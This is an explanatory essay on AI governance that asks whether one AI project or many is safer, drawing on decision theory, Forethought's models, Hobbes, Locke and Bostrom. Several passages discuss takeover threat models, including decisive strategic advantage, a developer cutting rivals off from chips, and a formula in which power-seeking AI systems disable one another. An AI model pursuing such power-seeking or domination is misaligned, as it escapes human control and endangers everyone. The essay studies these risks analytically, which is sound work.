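# Is a single AI project the safer choice? Multipolar catastrophe, concentrated control and risk aversion

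## What the dispute is about and what risk aversion means

People who study the governance of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how many organisations should build the most capable systems. Many think it is more cautious to spread control over many hands, because people have different values and make different mistakes, and no single person's character then determines the future. Others reply that rival AI powers may cause a catastrophe through inadequate safety work, accidents or war, so a cautious person should want one project in charge. Both sides appeal to caution, but they disagree partly because they mean different things by it.

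Suppose ten developers in several countries have AI systems of about equal power. If the wrong people gain control of one system, the other nine developers can resist them. But each developer knows that a rival may pull ahead during a month spent on testing, and any two developers, or the governments behind them, may come into conflict. If one organisation held a monopoly instead, it would have no rival to race against, but there would also be nobody to stop it from doing harm.

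The leading companies are discussing this choice themselves. In October 2026 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, described three possible endgames to his staff, according to Infobae's *Sam Altman advierte que la carrera por la IA podría terminar con* (2026), which relays reporting by The Information. Altman reportedly favours an international body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would audit the strongest systems before release and monitor the world's use of computing power. Under what he called the "Demis plan", after Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, the main laboratories would merge into one organisation modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. In the third endgame, which Altman called terrible, one developer reaches self-improving AI first and uses its wealth to cut every rival off from chips. The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames,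 including one company dominating all rivals* reports that he also told staff OpenAI must not lose ground to competitors.

### Developers, controllers and scope

The merger and the takeover of the chip supply both end with a single developer, but Altman condemned only the takeover. So people must care about more than the number of developers. The dispute involves at least three questions: how many organisations develop the most advanced AI, how many people or bodies decide what it does, and how much of the world the arrangement covers.

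A *single project* is one organisation with a legal or actual monopoly on developing the most advanced AI, either within a stated group of countries or worldwide. A *controller* is a person or body with a real say over what that AI is used for. The number of developers can differ from the number of controllers. If nine governments ran one project through a council in which no member could act alone, there would be one developer and nine controllers. If ten firms competed for customers but one president could give orders to all of them, there would be ten developers and one controller over the most important uses. Control is *broad* when many people with differing values share it, and *concentrated* when one person or a small group holds it.

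An organisation's legal form is a poor guide to who controls it, and counting firms doesn't show who is in control either. *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note from Forethought, a research group on the arrival of advanced AI, considers a private company that is first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities. By default the system would answer to the chief executive or to the company's governance structure, and the chief executive might outwit or ignore the board. The note adds that the company's home government starts with far more hard power than the company and can take it over, or threaten to.

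The scope of the proposed merger also matters. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* considers only merging projects within the West. It finds the matter very unclear but leans tentatively against merging because of the power it would concentrate. This conclusion can't be carried over to a worldwide monopoly, because a merger that ended the race among Western projects would still leave the merged project competing with any project in China.

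### Singletons, multipolar worlds and decisive leads

Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines a *singleton* as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain. It might be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine or even a moral code that everybody follows and enforces. A singleton can therefore have one controller or billions, and can contain any number of AI companies. Bostrom values its power to solve global coordination problems but fears that if it goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad with it. In a *multipolar world*, several independent actors hold comparable advanced AI and none can overrule the rest.

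A single project need not be a singleton, since it may obey a government or have foreign rivals. It might become one through an *intelligence explosion*, a period in which AI systems do the research that improves AI, so that progress speeds up sharply. If the explosion were large enough, the leading project might gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead in technology and other resources that allows complete domination of the world. Forethought suggests that such a lead might permit, for example, raising an army very rapidly or disarming other powers without bloodshed, but admits that this is speculation. The size of the lead would depend on how fast the explosion was, how long it lasted and how far the project could manage without outside suppliers.

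The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein put the matter of lead time into a formula, for the case of two power-seeking AI systems. The leader ends up alone if

attack time < lag + defence time,

where the attack time is how long the leader needs to prepare a disabling attack, the lag is how far the rival trails, and the defence time is how long the rival needs to protect itself. In one of their examples the lag averages 15 units of time, an attack takes 30 and a defence takes 3, and the chance that only one system survives is about 0.3%. With a lag of 60 and an attack time of 6, sole survival is practically certain. The model is crude (an attack either works or doesn't), but it does show that "ten rivals" underdescribes a world. Ten developers a fortnight apart may well stay ten, and ten developers a year apart may not.

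### The claim about variance

The usual argument for broad control is statistical. Suppose each controller steers an equal share of the world's resources and independently has an even chance of using it well. With one controller, the fraction of resources used well is either 0 or 1. With n controllers, the average is still 0.5, but the variance (the mean squared distance from the average) is 0.25/n. Going from one controller to ten lowers the standard deviation, the square root of the variance, from 0.5 to about 0.16.

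Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* has a more careful version. In its model, a few powerholders are strongly motivated to pursue the correct values, a few others want the same distant resources for something incompatible, and the rest don't much care about those resources. If the first group occurs at rate p and the second at rate q, the expected share of value achieved settles at p/(p + q) once there are enough powerholders. Adding more people after that reduces the variance without changing the expected value. With only a handful of powerholders, the argument is different and stronger, because probably none of them is strongly motivated to pursue the correct values, so each extra person raises the expected value too.

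This argument depends heavily on the controllers being independent of one another. Forethought notes that a small group that seized power would probably be close-knit and from similar backgrounds, and ten controllers who think alike are almost equivalent to one.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein apply the same reasoning to AI systems. If one in ten such systems shares humanity's values, a lone superintelligence has a 10% chance of being humanity's ally, while in a large population of systems a tenth would be allies. They tentatively prefer the large population. But they grant that humanity could become a civilian casualty of long-lasting conflict between the systems, and that if such conflict is likely enough, a lone superintelligence may be safer.

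That concession is the root of the main objection to the argument from variance. The averaging happens only in worlds that are still there to be averaged. Call extinction, or a comparably permanent loss of the future's value, through accident, war or loss of control over AI, a *catastrophe*, and call it a *multipolar catastrophe* if it happens because there are several independent AI powers. Give the ten controllers above a 20% chance of one, and count it as zero. Their average falls from 0.5 to 0.4 and their standard deviation rises from 0.16 to 0.24. The spread is still narrower than a lone controller's. What has gone is the premise that the averages are equal, and with it the reason for taking the narrower spread to be the better bet. (A lone controller can cause a catastrophe too, so this is no proof of the opposite.)

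Forethought models one form of the danger by adding "destroyers", any one of whom reduces the value of everything to zero. If one person in 10,000 is a destroyer, a group of 10,000 powerholders has only a 37% chance of containing none. Forethought guesses that the rate is between one in 10,000 and one in 100 million, in which case adding powerholders helps until there are about 10,000 and does harm beyond that. Forethought also thinks it rather unlikely that a lone actor could do so much damage, because the others would see it coming. That is reasonable, but the model includes only actors who want destruction or are reckless enough to risk it. It leaves out races and wars between fairly decent governments that fear each other, which can happen without any destroyer.

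### Four rules and one pair of lotteries

Economists usually call a person risk-averse about some good if they dislike a wider spread of possible amounts around the same average. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) uses this definition and shows that quite different attitudes can satisfy it. When the averages differ, these attitudes can lead to different choices. For example, suppose Lottery A gives 64 units of a good with probability 0.9 and nothing with probability 0.1, while Lottery B gives 100 or 25 units on a fair coin toss. The average is 57.6 for A and 62.5 for B, so someone indifferent to risk chooses B.

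The simplest cautious rule is to choose the option with the lowest variance:

Var = Σ pᵢ(xᵢ − m)²,

where xᵢ is an outcome, pᵢ its probability and m the average. The variance is 369 for A and 1,406 for B, so the rule picks A. Taken alone it is a bad rule. It punishes B for the chance of 100 points just as it does for the chance of 25, and it would rank certain extinction above any hopeful gamble, because a certainty has no variance. People who appeal to low variance nearly always assume equal averages, whether or not they mention it.

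Expected utility theory, the orthodox account of rational choice, puts the caution into the value of the outcomes:

EU = Σ pᵢu(xᵢ),

where u turns points into value. If u is concave, each extra point adds less than the one before. Take u(x) = √x. Lottery A then scores 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 and lottery B scores 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5, so the rule picks B. The square root makes the drop from 25 points to nothing hurt as much as the drop from 100 to 25.

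A concave utility function may not represent an attitude to risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares two coffee drinkers who both prefer one cup for certain to a coin toss between none and two. One doesn't want a second cup. The other would enjoy the second as much as the first but wants to be sure of getting at least one. Expected utility theory has to give both the same concave utility function. The theory also has trouble accounting for caution about small bets. The economist Matthew Rabin proved that an expected utility maximiser who refuses, at every level of wealth, a coin toss between losing $100 and winning $110 must also refuse to stake $1,000 on a coin toss, however large the prize.

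The philosopher Lara Buchak proposed an alternative in her book *Risk and Rationality* (2013). Order the outcomes from worst to best. Start with the worst, which the chooser is sure to get at least, then add each improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well:

REU = u(x₁) + Σ r(P(at least xᵢ)) × (u(xᵢ) − u(xᵢ₋₁)), summed from i = 2.

This is *risk-weighted expected utility*. If r(p) = p, it is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², an improvement with an 80% chance gets a weight of 0.64 and one with a 30% chance gets 0.09. *Precis of Risk and Rationality* (Buchak 2017) applies the squared weighting to a choice between a stable job worth 4 and a start-up whose expected utility is 4.01. The start-up's score drops to 3.10, so the cautious person keeps the job.

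Setting utility equal to points isolates the effect of the weighting. Lottery A scores 0.9² × 64 = 51.84 and Lottery B scores 25 + 0.5² × 75 = 43.75, so A ranks higher under this rule, whereas B ranked higher under the square-root utility. B scores lower here because squaring reduces the weight on its one-half chance of 100 points to a quarter.

The squared weighting can also accommodate the Allais paradox, a pattern of choices that no utility function can explain. Most people prefer a sure $1 million to a lottery with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most of the same people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Suppose $5 million has twice the utility of $1 million. Under Buchak's rule with squared weights, the sure million then scores 1 and the lottery 0.99, while the 10% chance of $5 million scores 0.020 and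 the 11% chance of $1 million scores 0.012, which matches both preferences. Critics object that people who choose like this may fail to carry out their own plans or may turn down free information. Buchak argues that none of the arguments for expected utility as the only rational rule succeeds.

Safety-first ignores averages altogether. The chooser sets a floor and minimises the probability of ending below it:

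minimise P(x < floor).

The rule comes from A. D. Roy's work on investment. *Comment* (2009), a note in the finance literature, contrasts Roy's aim of economic survival with Harry Markowitz's aim of maximising the investor's expected utility. If the floor is 10 points, lottery A falls below it with probability 0.1 and lottery B never does, so the rule picks B. If the floor is 30, B falls short half the time and the rule picks A. The limiting case is *maximin*, which chooses the option with the best worst outcome. Here that means a floor of 25, the highest level either lottery is certain to reach, so maximin picks B.

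| Rule | Lottery A | Lottery B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average | 57.6 | 62.5 | B |
| Lowest variance | 369 | 1,406 | A |
| Expected utility, u(x) = √x | 7.2 | 7.5 | B |
| Risk-weighted, r(p) = p² | 51.84 | 43.75 | A |
| Safety-first, floor 10 | 0.1 below | 0 below | B |
| Safety-first, floor 30 | 0.1 below | 0.5 below | A |
| Maximin | 0 | 25 | B |

### Why an attitude to risk does not identify the riskier option

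Greater risk aversion does not always shift the choice in the same direction. Replacing p² in Buchak's rule with higher powers of p makes the chooser steadily more risk-averse. With p¹, the chooser prefers lottery B. From p² to p⁸, they prefer lottery A. From p⁹ on, they prefer B again, because almost nothing counts by then except the worst case, and B's is better. So we can't check the claim that a risk-averse person would choose A until we know how risk-averse the person is and which rule they follow.

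Each of these rules takes the possible outcomes as given, and all but maximin also need probabilities. If lottery A's chance of paying nothing rises from 10% to 20%, its risk-weighted score falls to 40.96, below B's 43.75, even though the chooser's attitude to risk hasn't changed. Someone who rejects a single project "because I'm risk-averse" has already assumed something about how often rival AI powers fight and how often a monopoly goes wrong, and the argument depends mostly on those assumptions.

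The values of the outcomes must also come from outside the rule. *Tyranny* here means permanent rule by one person or a small group that nobody else can remove. It is separate from catastrophe because people live through it, and some would rank it only a little above extinction while others would rank it far above. Under safety-first, the choice may depend entirely on whether tyranny lies above or below the floor. The probabilities must include *transition risk*, which is the danger of reaching an arrangement rather than of living under it. A worldwide monopoly might be peaceful once established and still be a terrible gamble if establishing it requires forcing several nuclear-armed states to give up their own projects.

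## The case that broad control is the safer choice

Averaging protects the world from a bad controller only if the other controllers are different. People who favour broad control therefore have to say how different the controllers would be, and why a narrower spread of outcomes is better if the average is the same. Their best answer is that broad control may also change the average.

### How much protection averaging gives

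Suppose we could score each possible controller on how well they would use power, and the scores have variance s². If N independent controllers each direct an equal share of the world's resources, their average score has variance s²/N.

People who end up sharing power usually have a good deal in common, though. Let k be the correlation between any two controllers' scores, which is 0 if one person's score gives no clue to another's and 1 if the scores always match. The sum of N scores has N variance terms of s² and N(N − 1) covariance terms of ks². Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average:

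Var = s²(k + (1 − k)/N).

Adding people shrinks the (1 − k)/N part but leaves k unchanged. If k is 0.2, the variance is 0.24s² with twenty people and 0.20s² with a million, which is about the same as with five completely independent people. Increasing the number from twenty to a million therefore makes little difference.

In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) studied the same problem for someone who consults several sources with related errors. They showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that with positive dependence the value of each further source can fall very rapidly. Averages behave the same way whether they are taken over sources' reports or controllers' actions.

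If k is 0.8, a value chosen only for illustration, a dozen colleagues who have run a company or a ministry together for years and then seize power count as 1.22 independent people. Adding twelve more colleagues of the same kind raises the figure only to 1.24, so a ruling group that promotes its own deputies remains almost as close to a dictatorship as before. Adding twelve people whose values are unrelated to the original dozen's raises it to about 2.45.

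Forethought comes to a similar view by thinking about how rulers form their opinions. A lone dictator may have only yes-men for company, and so may a small clique with one ideology. Equals who disagree can challenge each other. Forethought expects most of this benefit to come from moving from one powerholder to somewhere between ten and a hundred, or from one like-minded group to several, provided that they actually talk to each other and don't retreat to flattering friends and flattering AI systems. (A shared adviser would cause trouble too. If every controller asks the same AI system what to do, a flaw in that system reaches all of them at once, however different they were to begin with.)

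The argument also applies to mistakes. *Red-teaming* means deliberately attacking a system to find its faults. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, a post from the Foresight Institute, which funds work on decentralised AI, argues that one organisation will typically do less of it than an ecosystem of developers and users. Suppose each of five teams has a 30% chance of missing a dangerous flaw. All five will miss it 0.24% of the time if their methods are unrelated, but 30% of the time if they share a blind spot. A monopoly could admit outside testers, so this supports openness as much as it supports having many developers.

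Averaging the values of more people doesn't improve the average. If people who scramble for power have worse values than the rest of us, dividing power among a thousand of them will very reliably produce a poor result. Forethought thinks that many of the ways power becomes concentrated do favor people with worse values, and counts this as a further reason to spread power more widely. But that benefit comes from changing who holds power, so giving it to one ordinary citizen chosen by lottery would bring some of the same benefit.

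### Why spreading power can raise the average

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse claim that a small ruling group makes a very good future less likely, because it is less likely to include anyone with the correct moral views. A reader called OscarD found a gap in this reasoning in response to their summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025). A small group drawn at random is more likely to contain nobody with the right views, but it is also more likely to contain an unusually high proportion of such people. The expected share of power held by people with the right views is the same for a small group as for a large one.

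OscarD then supplied the missing premise, that the value of the future is a concave function of the share of power in good hands, so moving from 1% to 10% makes the future less than ten times as good. If that is true, concentration does lower the expected value. MacAskill replied the next day that he and Moorhouse had meant to make this argument.

Forethought expects concavity because it expects groups with different values to trade. A rich collector who badly wants every coin with Julius Caesar's head on it can buy most of them with a tiny fraction of the world's money, because other people care less about those coins. Forethought applies the same reasoning to space. If most people want a pleasant human civilisation in the Milky Way and a small minority wants to fill the universe with happy beings, the majority can have the Milky Way and the minority everything else, which gives each side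 nearly all it wanted. Once a minority with good values has enough power to make such deals, a larger share of power adds less value.

Suppose, for illustration, that one person in ten has good values, and that the value of the future is the square root of the share of power those people hold. With one controller, there is a 10% chance that the future is worth 1, and otherwise it is worth 0, so the expected value is 0.10. Ten independent controllers have a 65% chance of including at least one good person, and one is enough for a value of 0.32. Their expected value is about 0.25. With a very large number of controllers, the expected value approaches 0.32, even though the expected share of power held by good people is 10% in every case.

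The concavity in this calculation means that each additional share of power achieves less than the one before. A person who simply maximises expected value, with no aversion to risk, would therefore spread power too.

Factions competing for power also have a self-interested reason to accept broad control. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, pointed out that agents with different values may all do better in expectation by compromising than by fighting for everything. If the value a faction gets is the square root of its share of the resources, a one-in-ten chance of total victory is worth 0.10 to it, while a guaranteed tenth of the resources is worth 0.32.

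### When concavity fails or turns round

Moorhouse agreed with OscarD that on certain concave views, it matters a great deal that at least some people act on the right values. But he replied that reasonable views of this kind tend to be more sensitive to bad outcomes than to good ones. There may be particular ways to cause great harm, in which case the expected amount of bad could grow with the number of actors, much as the expected amount of good does.

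If one person in ten in the example is malign, and harm equals the square root of the share of power that malign people hold, going from one controller to ten raises the expected harm from 0.10 to about 0.25. The extra harm exactly cancels the extra good, so spreading power makes things worse if harms count for more than benefits.

Threats are one way for this to happen. Someone who cares nothing about animals can threaten to mistreat a great many of them to extort resources from someone who does care. Forethought warns that carrying out threats with even a small share of resources could destroy most of the future's value if bads weigh more heavily than goods. It is unsure whether all parties would agree to a legal system that prevented such threats, or whether that system would be stable, and admits that it hasn't looked into the subject deeply.

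Trade also works poorly between people who want as much as possible of the same thing. Two groups that want every galaxy for worship, but of different gods, have little to offer each other. Forethought expects more people to have such unlimited wants once they are extremely rich and have satisfied their ordinary ones. If trade achieves nothing, value is proportional to the share of power in good hands, so the curve is a straight line. Spreading power then reduces the variance in value without changing the average.

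How controllers reach decisions can even reverse the curve. Suppose a council of nine votes by simple majority and applies the winning values everywhere. If each member has a 10% chance of having good values, the chance of a good majority is less than one in a thousand, far worse than a lone controller's 10%. If each member has a 60% chance, the council has a 73% chance of a good majority, compared with 60% for a lone controller. Majority voting amplifies whichever tendency the members already have, and Forethought notes that a majority could also ban what a minority values most. Anyone who relies on the square-root calculation therefore has to want institutions that divide resources or allow bargaining, not just a large electorate.

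People whose wants are unlimited can still gain by agreeing on how to use their resources. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* gives the example of a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill their galaxy with simulations of themselves, which nobody else values, or with happy civilisations, which everybody values. Each person values a galaxy of their own simulations a thousand times as much as a galaxy of happy civilisations, so anyone acting alone chooses simulations. If all million agree to build happy civilisations instead, each person gets a million galaxies of something they value a thousandth as much, and ends up a thousand times better off.

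More generally, if people value the shared good at a fraction m of their private one, the deal needs at least 1/m participants, so a single ruler would never make it. Forethought guesses that m could be anywhere from one in a million to one, with every order of magnitude equally likely. On that guess, sharing power more widely keeps bringing gains until about a million people share it.

The agreement must be binding, because each owner would prefer that the other 999,999 pay. Forethought finds that voluntary contracts are surprisingly bad at preventing this free-riding, even with very advanced technology. It favours broadly distributed power under a government that can tax, and warns against a world of millions of independent states where nobody can compel contributions. It also finds that the result disappears under some plausible preferences, for instance if people spend a fixed fraction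 of their income on each kind of good whatever the price. The thing that everybody wants a little of might also be worthless or cruel.

### A model with four kinds of people

Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* gives a numerical model with three kinds of powerholder besides the destroyers. *Bodhisattvas* (a Buddhist word for people on the path to enlightenment who work for the good of all) want to fill as much of the universe as possible with many kinds of flourishing beings. *Rivals* want the same resources just as strongly, but for an incompatible purpose, such as keeping space untouched or filling it with copies of themselves. *Easygoers*, who make up nearly everyone, may care about the Milky Way but not much about anything beyond it.

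After the intelligence explosion, the powerholders auction off space. Easygoers bid up the price of nearby space, but distant galaxies stay cheap. B bodhisattvas and R rivals, all with equal budgets, therefore split the distant galaxies. The fraction of possible value that humanity achieves is B/(R + B), or zero if there are no bodhisattvas.

With bodhisattvas at rate p and rivals at rate q, a group of N people includes neither kind with probability (1 − p − q)^N. Otherwise, the bodhisattvas can expect the share p/(p + q) given earlier. So

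expected value = p/(p + q) × (1 − (1 − p − q)^N).

If both rates are one in 10,000, this comes to 0.5(1 − 0.9998^N), which levels off at 0.5 well before N reaches 100,000.

Destroyers, any one of whom ruins everything, may also occur at a rate d. If bodhisattvas and rivals still occur at a rate of one in 10,000 each, the formula becomes 0.5((1 − d)^N − (0.9998 − d)^N). In the last column of the table, d is one in 100,000.

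| Powerholders | Expected value without destroyers | Expected value with destroyers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 10,000 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| 100,000 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.50 | below 0.0001 |

With destroyers included, the expected value peaks at 0.41 for a group of about 15,000 people. Destroyers make almost no difference in groups of up to about 1,000, because a group without a bodhisattva has little value to lose.

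Forethought doubts that a lone actor could do so much damage, and accounting for that doubt raises the best number of powerholders considerably. If there is a 10% chance that one destroyer is able to ruin everything, the expected value is 0.43 with 10,000 powerholders, 0.47 with 100,000 and 0.45 with a million. A remote possibility of lone destruction is therefore a weak reason to stop at 10,000.

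### The preferred range and what it depends on

Forethought puts the best number of powerholders at roughly 10,000 to 1,000,000. The search for bodhisattvas and the funding of shared goods both favour going up to about a million, while the risk of including destroyers favours staying closer to 10,000. People with rare moral insights might also need power of their own to develop those insights and win a hearing. But this isn't a reason to go above about 10,000, because a group of that size probably includes somebody willing to have AI systems examine every known moral outlook and millions of invented ones.

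On these models, moving from one ruler to 10,000 matters far more than moving from a million to everybody alive. Forethought therefore concludes that preventing a coup by a handful of people deserves more attention than preventing a general rise in wealth inequality.

The numbers are uncertain. Forethought estimates the rate of bodhisattvas by multiplying three guesses: the share of people committed enough to doing good (0.1% to 50%), the share of those who would reflect in the right way (10% to 50%), and the share of those who start from the right intuitions (1% to 100%). The result ranges from one person in a million to about one in four. If bodhisattvas and rivals each made up a tenth of the population, ten controllers would already achieve 0.45 out of a possible 0.50, so there would be little reason to look for thousands. With the same share of rivals but only one bodhisattva in 10,000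 people, no number of controllers would raise the average above about 0.001.

Forethought also assumes that any two powerholders differ as much as two living people chosen at random, but members of a close-knit group would differ less. Suppose 10,000 powerholders are divided into 100 blocs of 100, and everyone within a bloc has the same values. The model then has only 100 independent draws, and the expected value falls from 0.43 to 0.01. A ruling party with 10,000 members may therefore be far from the preferred range.

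The models leave out several considerations, including that extreme concentration of power is unfair and that the people who achieve it often do so illegitimately. Forethought believes that counting these would raise the best number, and its overall guess is that the right amount of diversity is above the range.

What the model counts as zero matters most to anyone who favors broad control out of caution. A lone controller picked at random is almost certainly an easygoer, and the model assigns no value to a future run by one. Yet by Forethought's own description, an easygoer may well want the Milky Way full of flourishing people. That future is worthless only in comparison with what the rest of the universe could have held. The model therefore supports broad control as a way to get more chances at an enormously valuable future. Someone following a safety-first rule, with a decent life for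 humanity as the minimum, would have no objection to the lone easygoer and would see each extra powerholder as one more chance of a destroyer.

Forethought says that its assumption of unlimited returns may be wrong, and that diminishing returns would probably strengthen the case for diversity. This is plausible if a lone ruler might be cruel or indifferent to everyone else, because then the averaging argument applies fully. But the four types don't include a cruel ruler who leaves people alive, so the simple formula with s² and k is more relevant to protection against tyranny than the auction model.

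### Whether the controllers survive one another

*Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) divides the value of the future into two factors: the probability of getting through this century without losing nearly everything, and the value of what follows if we do. Averaging, trade and the search for rare good people all concern the second factor, so they help only if the controllers don't destroy one another first.

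The more broad control improves the second factor, the more danger it can bring and still be worthwhile. In the square-root example, having ten controllers instead of one raised the expected value from 0.10 to 0.25. If a lone controller carried no risk of catastrophe, ten controllers could carry a risk of almost 60% and still have the higher expected value. In the straight-line example, any extra risk gives broad control the lower expected value.

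In MacAskill's example, humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and the future if it does is worth 10% of the best feasible one. Raising that 10% to 12.5% would be worth as much as removing the 20% risk of catastrophe. Someone who maximises the average outcome should therefore accept considerable risk for a modest improvement in values, but someone whose first concern is humanity's survival would refuse that trade and could fairly call refusing the cautious choice.

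*Multipolar AI is Underrated* concedes that a world of many AI powers has serious dangers. More people could launch attacks that threaten civilisation, any of the powers might attempt a takeover, and all could become stuck in competition that none wants. The post offers remedies, such as AI agents that negotiate and verify agreements for their owners, but these are proposals for research. Each separate developer also adds another chance of an AI accident, which the averaging formula does not include.

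These dangers come mainly from the number of separate AI powers, though, and much of the benefit of broad control comes from the number of people with a say. A million voters who share one government and one AI project also share one arsenal. They could still bargain, fund what they all value and outvote a fanatic, as long as the project answered to them. Ten governments that each command their own advanced AI may have fewer people in control, yet they run the risk of a catastrophic conflict with one another every year.

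## The case that one controller is the safer choice

In *Leviathan* (1651), published as the English civil wars were ending, Thomas Hobbes gave the classic argument for putting one authority in charge. Without a common power that they all feared, he expected people to fight over goods, out of distrust and for reputation. Even the weakest person can kill the strongest by stealth or with the help of others, so everyone has reason to fear everyone else, and anyone who expects an attack has reason to strike first. People who would much rather live in peace can therefore end up in a war of all against all. Hobbes's solution was for everyone to submit to a sovereign, either one person or an assembly. He admitted that unlimited power has drawbacks, but thought the worst any government does to its people is hardly noticeable compared with the miseries of civil war.

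John Locke answered the defenders of absolute rule in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). He thought they took people for fools who guard against polecats and foxes but feel safe with lions. He also argued that it is much worse to be at the mercy of one man who commands 100,000 others than of 100,000 separate men, because the commander's will is no better than anybody else's but his force is 100,000 times stronger.

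Locke wanted a government, but one with limited powers that the people could replace if it betrayed their trust. That position is compatible with a single AI project, as long as many people control it and can take it away from anyone who abuses it.

Advanced AI would weaken one of Hobbes's assumptions and one of Locke's. Hobbes expected sovereigns to look after their subjects because a ruler's strength depended on theirs, but a ruler whose soldiers and workers are AI systems doesn't need strong subjects. Locke relied on the people's ability to rise up against a tyrant, but a controller with a decisive strategic advantage could defeat any uprising.

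Hobbes also didn't argue for a sovereign over all states. He compared kings to gladiators with their weapons pointed at each other, but thought their standoff caused far less misery than a war between individuals, because each king protected the work of his own subjects. His argument supports a worldwide AI monopoly only if AI will make whole countries as vulnerable to each other as individuals are without a government.

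### Problems that call for a common authority

Bostrom extends the argument to the whole world. He wants a singleton to solve coordination problems such as the arms race, which is costly even if it never leads to war, and a race to colonise space. A model by the economist Robin Hanson predicts that, unless a singleton prevents it, competing colonisers will burn up resources that everybody could have shared.

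Bostrom's list also includes extreme inequality, which could arise if a state, a small group or one person gained a decisive lead in technology and used it to take an enormous share of the world's resources. The winner might then become a singleton. If people had set up a singleton beforehand, they could have arranged a fairer division.

This argument favors an early singleton with many controllers as protection against a later one with few. It is strongest if a singleton will form anyway. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form one, partly because human societies have grown from bands to chiefdoms to nation states and international bodies. Someone who doubts that forecast can reply that setting up a singleton early creates a concentration of power that might otherwise never have arisen.

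### How competition could remove what people value

The last item on Bostrom's list is evolution. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes how humanity could lose everything it values without any war or accident. Bostrom imagines that people learn to run copies of human minds on computers. These *uploads* can duplicate themselves, and they compete for work. An upload can save money by hiring specialised modules for arithmetic, language and personal decisions. Uploads that insist on doing their own thinking eventually lose out to cheaper rivals. The result could be a rich and complicated economy in which nobody is conscious. In a milder version, the workers remain conscious, but love, play and art disappear because they aren't profitable.

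Even a slightly faster-growing group will eventually outnumber the rest if the difference persists. Suppose 1% of a population only expands, and grows by 10% a year, while the other 99% spend a little on things they enjoy and grow by 9%. The expanders will make up half of the population after about 500 years. Uploads could copy themselves much faster than this. If the expanders double every ten days and the others every eleven, the expanders will reach half in two years.

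Bostrom considers two remedies. One is to stop ruthless competitors from appearing. But learning and new combinations of modules can turn ordinary minds into ruthless ones, and some people alive today would gladly give up leisure for growth. Preventing every such change might require a completely static society. The other remedy is to change the incentives, for example by taxing outsourcing and subsidising minds that enjoy their lives. A country that did this alone would grow more slowly than its rivals, and selection would continue between countries instead of within them. Only a singleton, an authority with no outside competitors, could keep the policy up indefinitely.

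Bostrom doubts it would be enough for people who value such minds to pay for them. Ruthless competitors might steal from these people or claim unowned parts of space first. The values of the original population might change over the ages. Free-riding would also leave the cause short of money.

Bostrom claims only that nobody has good grounds for confidence that evolution won't go this way. He also sees a possible escape without a planned singleton. If advanced minds can bind themselves permanently to an alliance, some of those that enjoy their lives might join the winning side in a war over resources and be safe afterwards. But the winning alliance would itself be a singleton, and it would have taken a war to create it.

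The argument is for an authority that can set the rules of competition and never lose its power. A stable alliance of leading governments could be such an authority even while thousands of firms built AI, but a single project would not be one if it broke up after holding its monopoly for ten years.

### The urn of inventions

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) concerns sudden dangers. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey ones do some harm, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has drawn no black ball so far, which Bostrom attributes more to luck than to care.

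The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the *semi-anarchic default condition*. In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from secretly doing serious harm, no institution can reliably make states cooperate when vital interests are at stake, and people have a wide range of motives, including a few people who would destroy civilisation even if they suffered badly for it. Devastation means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

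Bostrom's best-known example is a world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Most people would never do it, but among billions of people somebody would. If advanced AI can design weapons that are as easy to make, restricting access to AI looks attractive, but the restriction would have to be very tight. Bostrom doesn't know whether such a weapon would let an average person kill a million people, ten million, a billion or everyone, and he treats these possibilities as roughly equally likely. On that assumption, halving the number of people who want to use it lowers the risk by only about 5% or 10%. A monopoly that kept its AI from most people but had a copy stolen would therefore achieve very little.

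Bostrom also describes dangers from powerful actors with ordinary motives. If nuclear missiles had been easy to destroy in a surprise attack, each Cold War superpower would have had a strong incentive to attack first. An institution that could disarm both sides would remove that incentive. A related danger is harm that builds up from millions of small acts, such as much worse global warming. A common authority could compel every state to limit such harm.

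A monopoly offers less protection against honest mistakes. In 1954, American scientists expected the Castle Bravo bomb to yield 6 megatons, within a range of 4 to 8. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute to the reaction. An AI project with no rivals could make a similar error and go ahead in good faith.

A single controller might handle a known danger better. Bostrom supposes that the Manhattan Project had found a 1% chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and that another ten years of study would have settled the question. Its leaders would have wanted to wait, but might have gone ahead for fear that Germany would get the bomb first. A project with a worldwide monopoly could have waited the ten years because it had no rival to beat.

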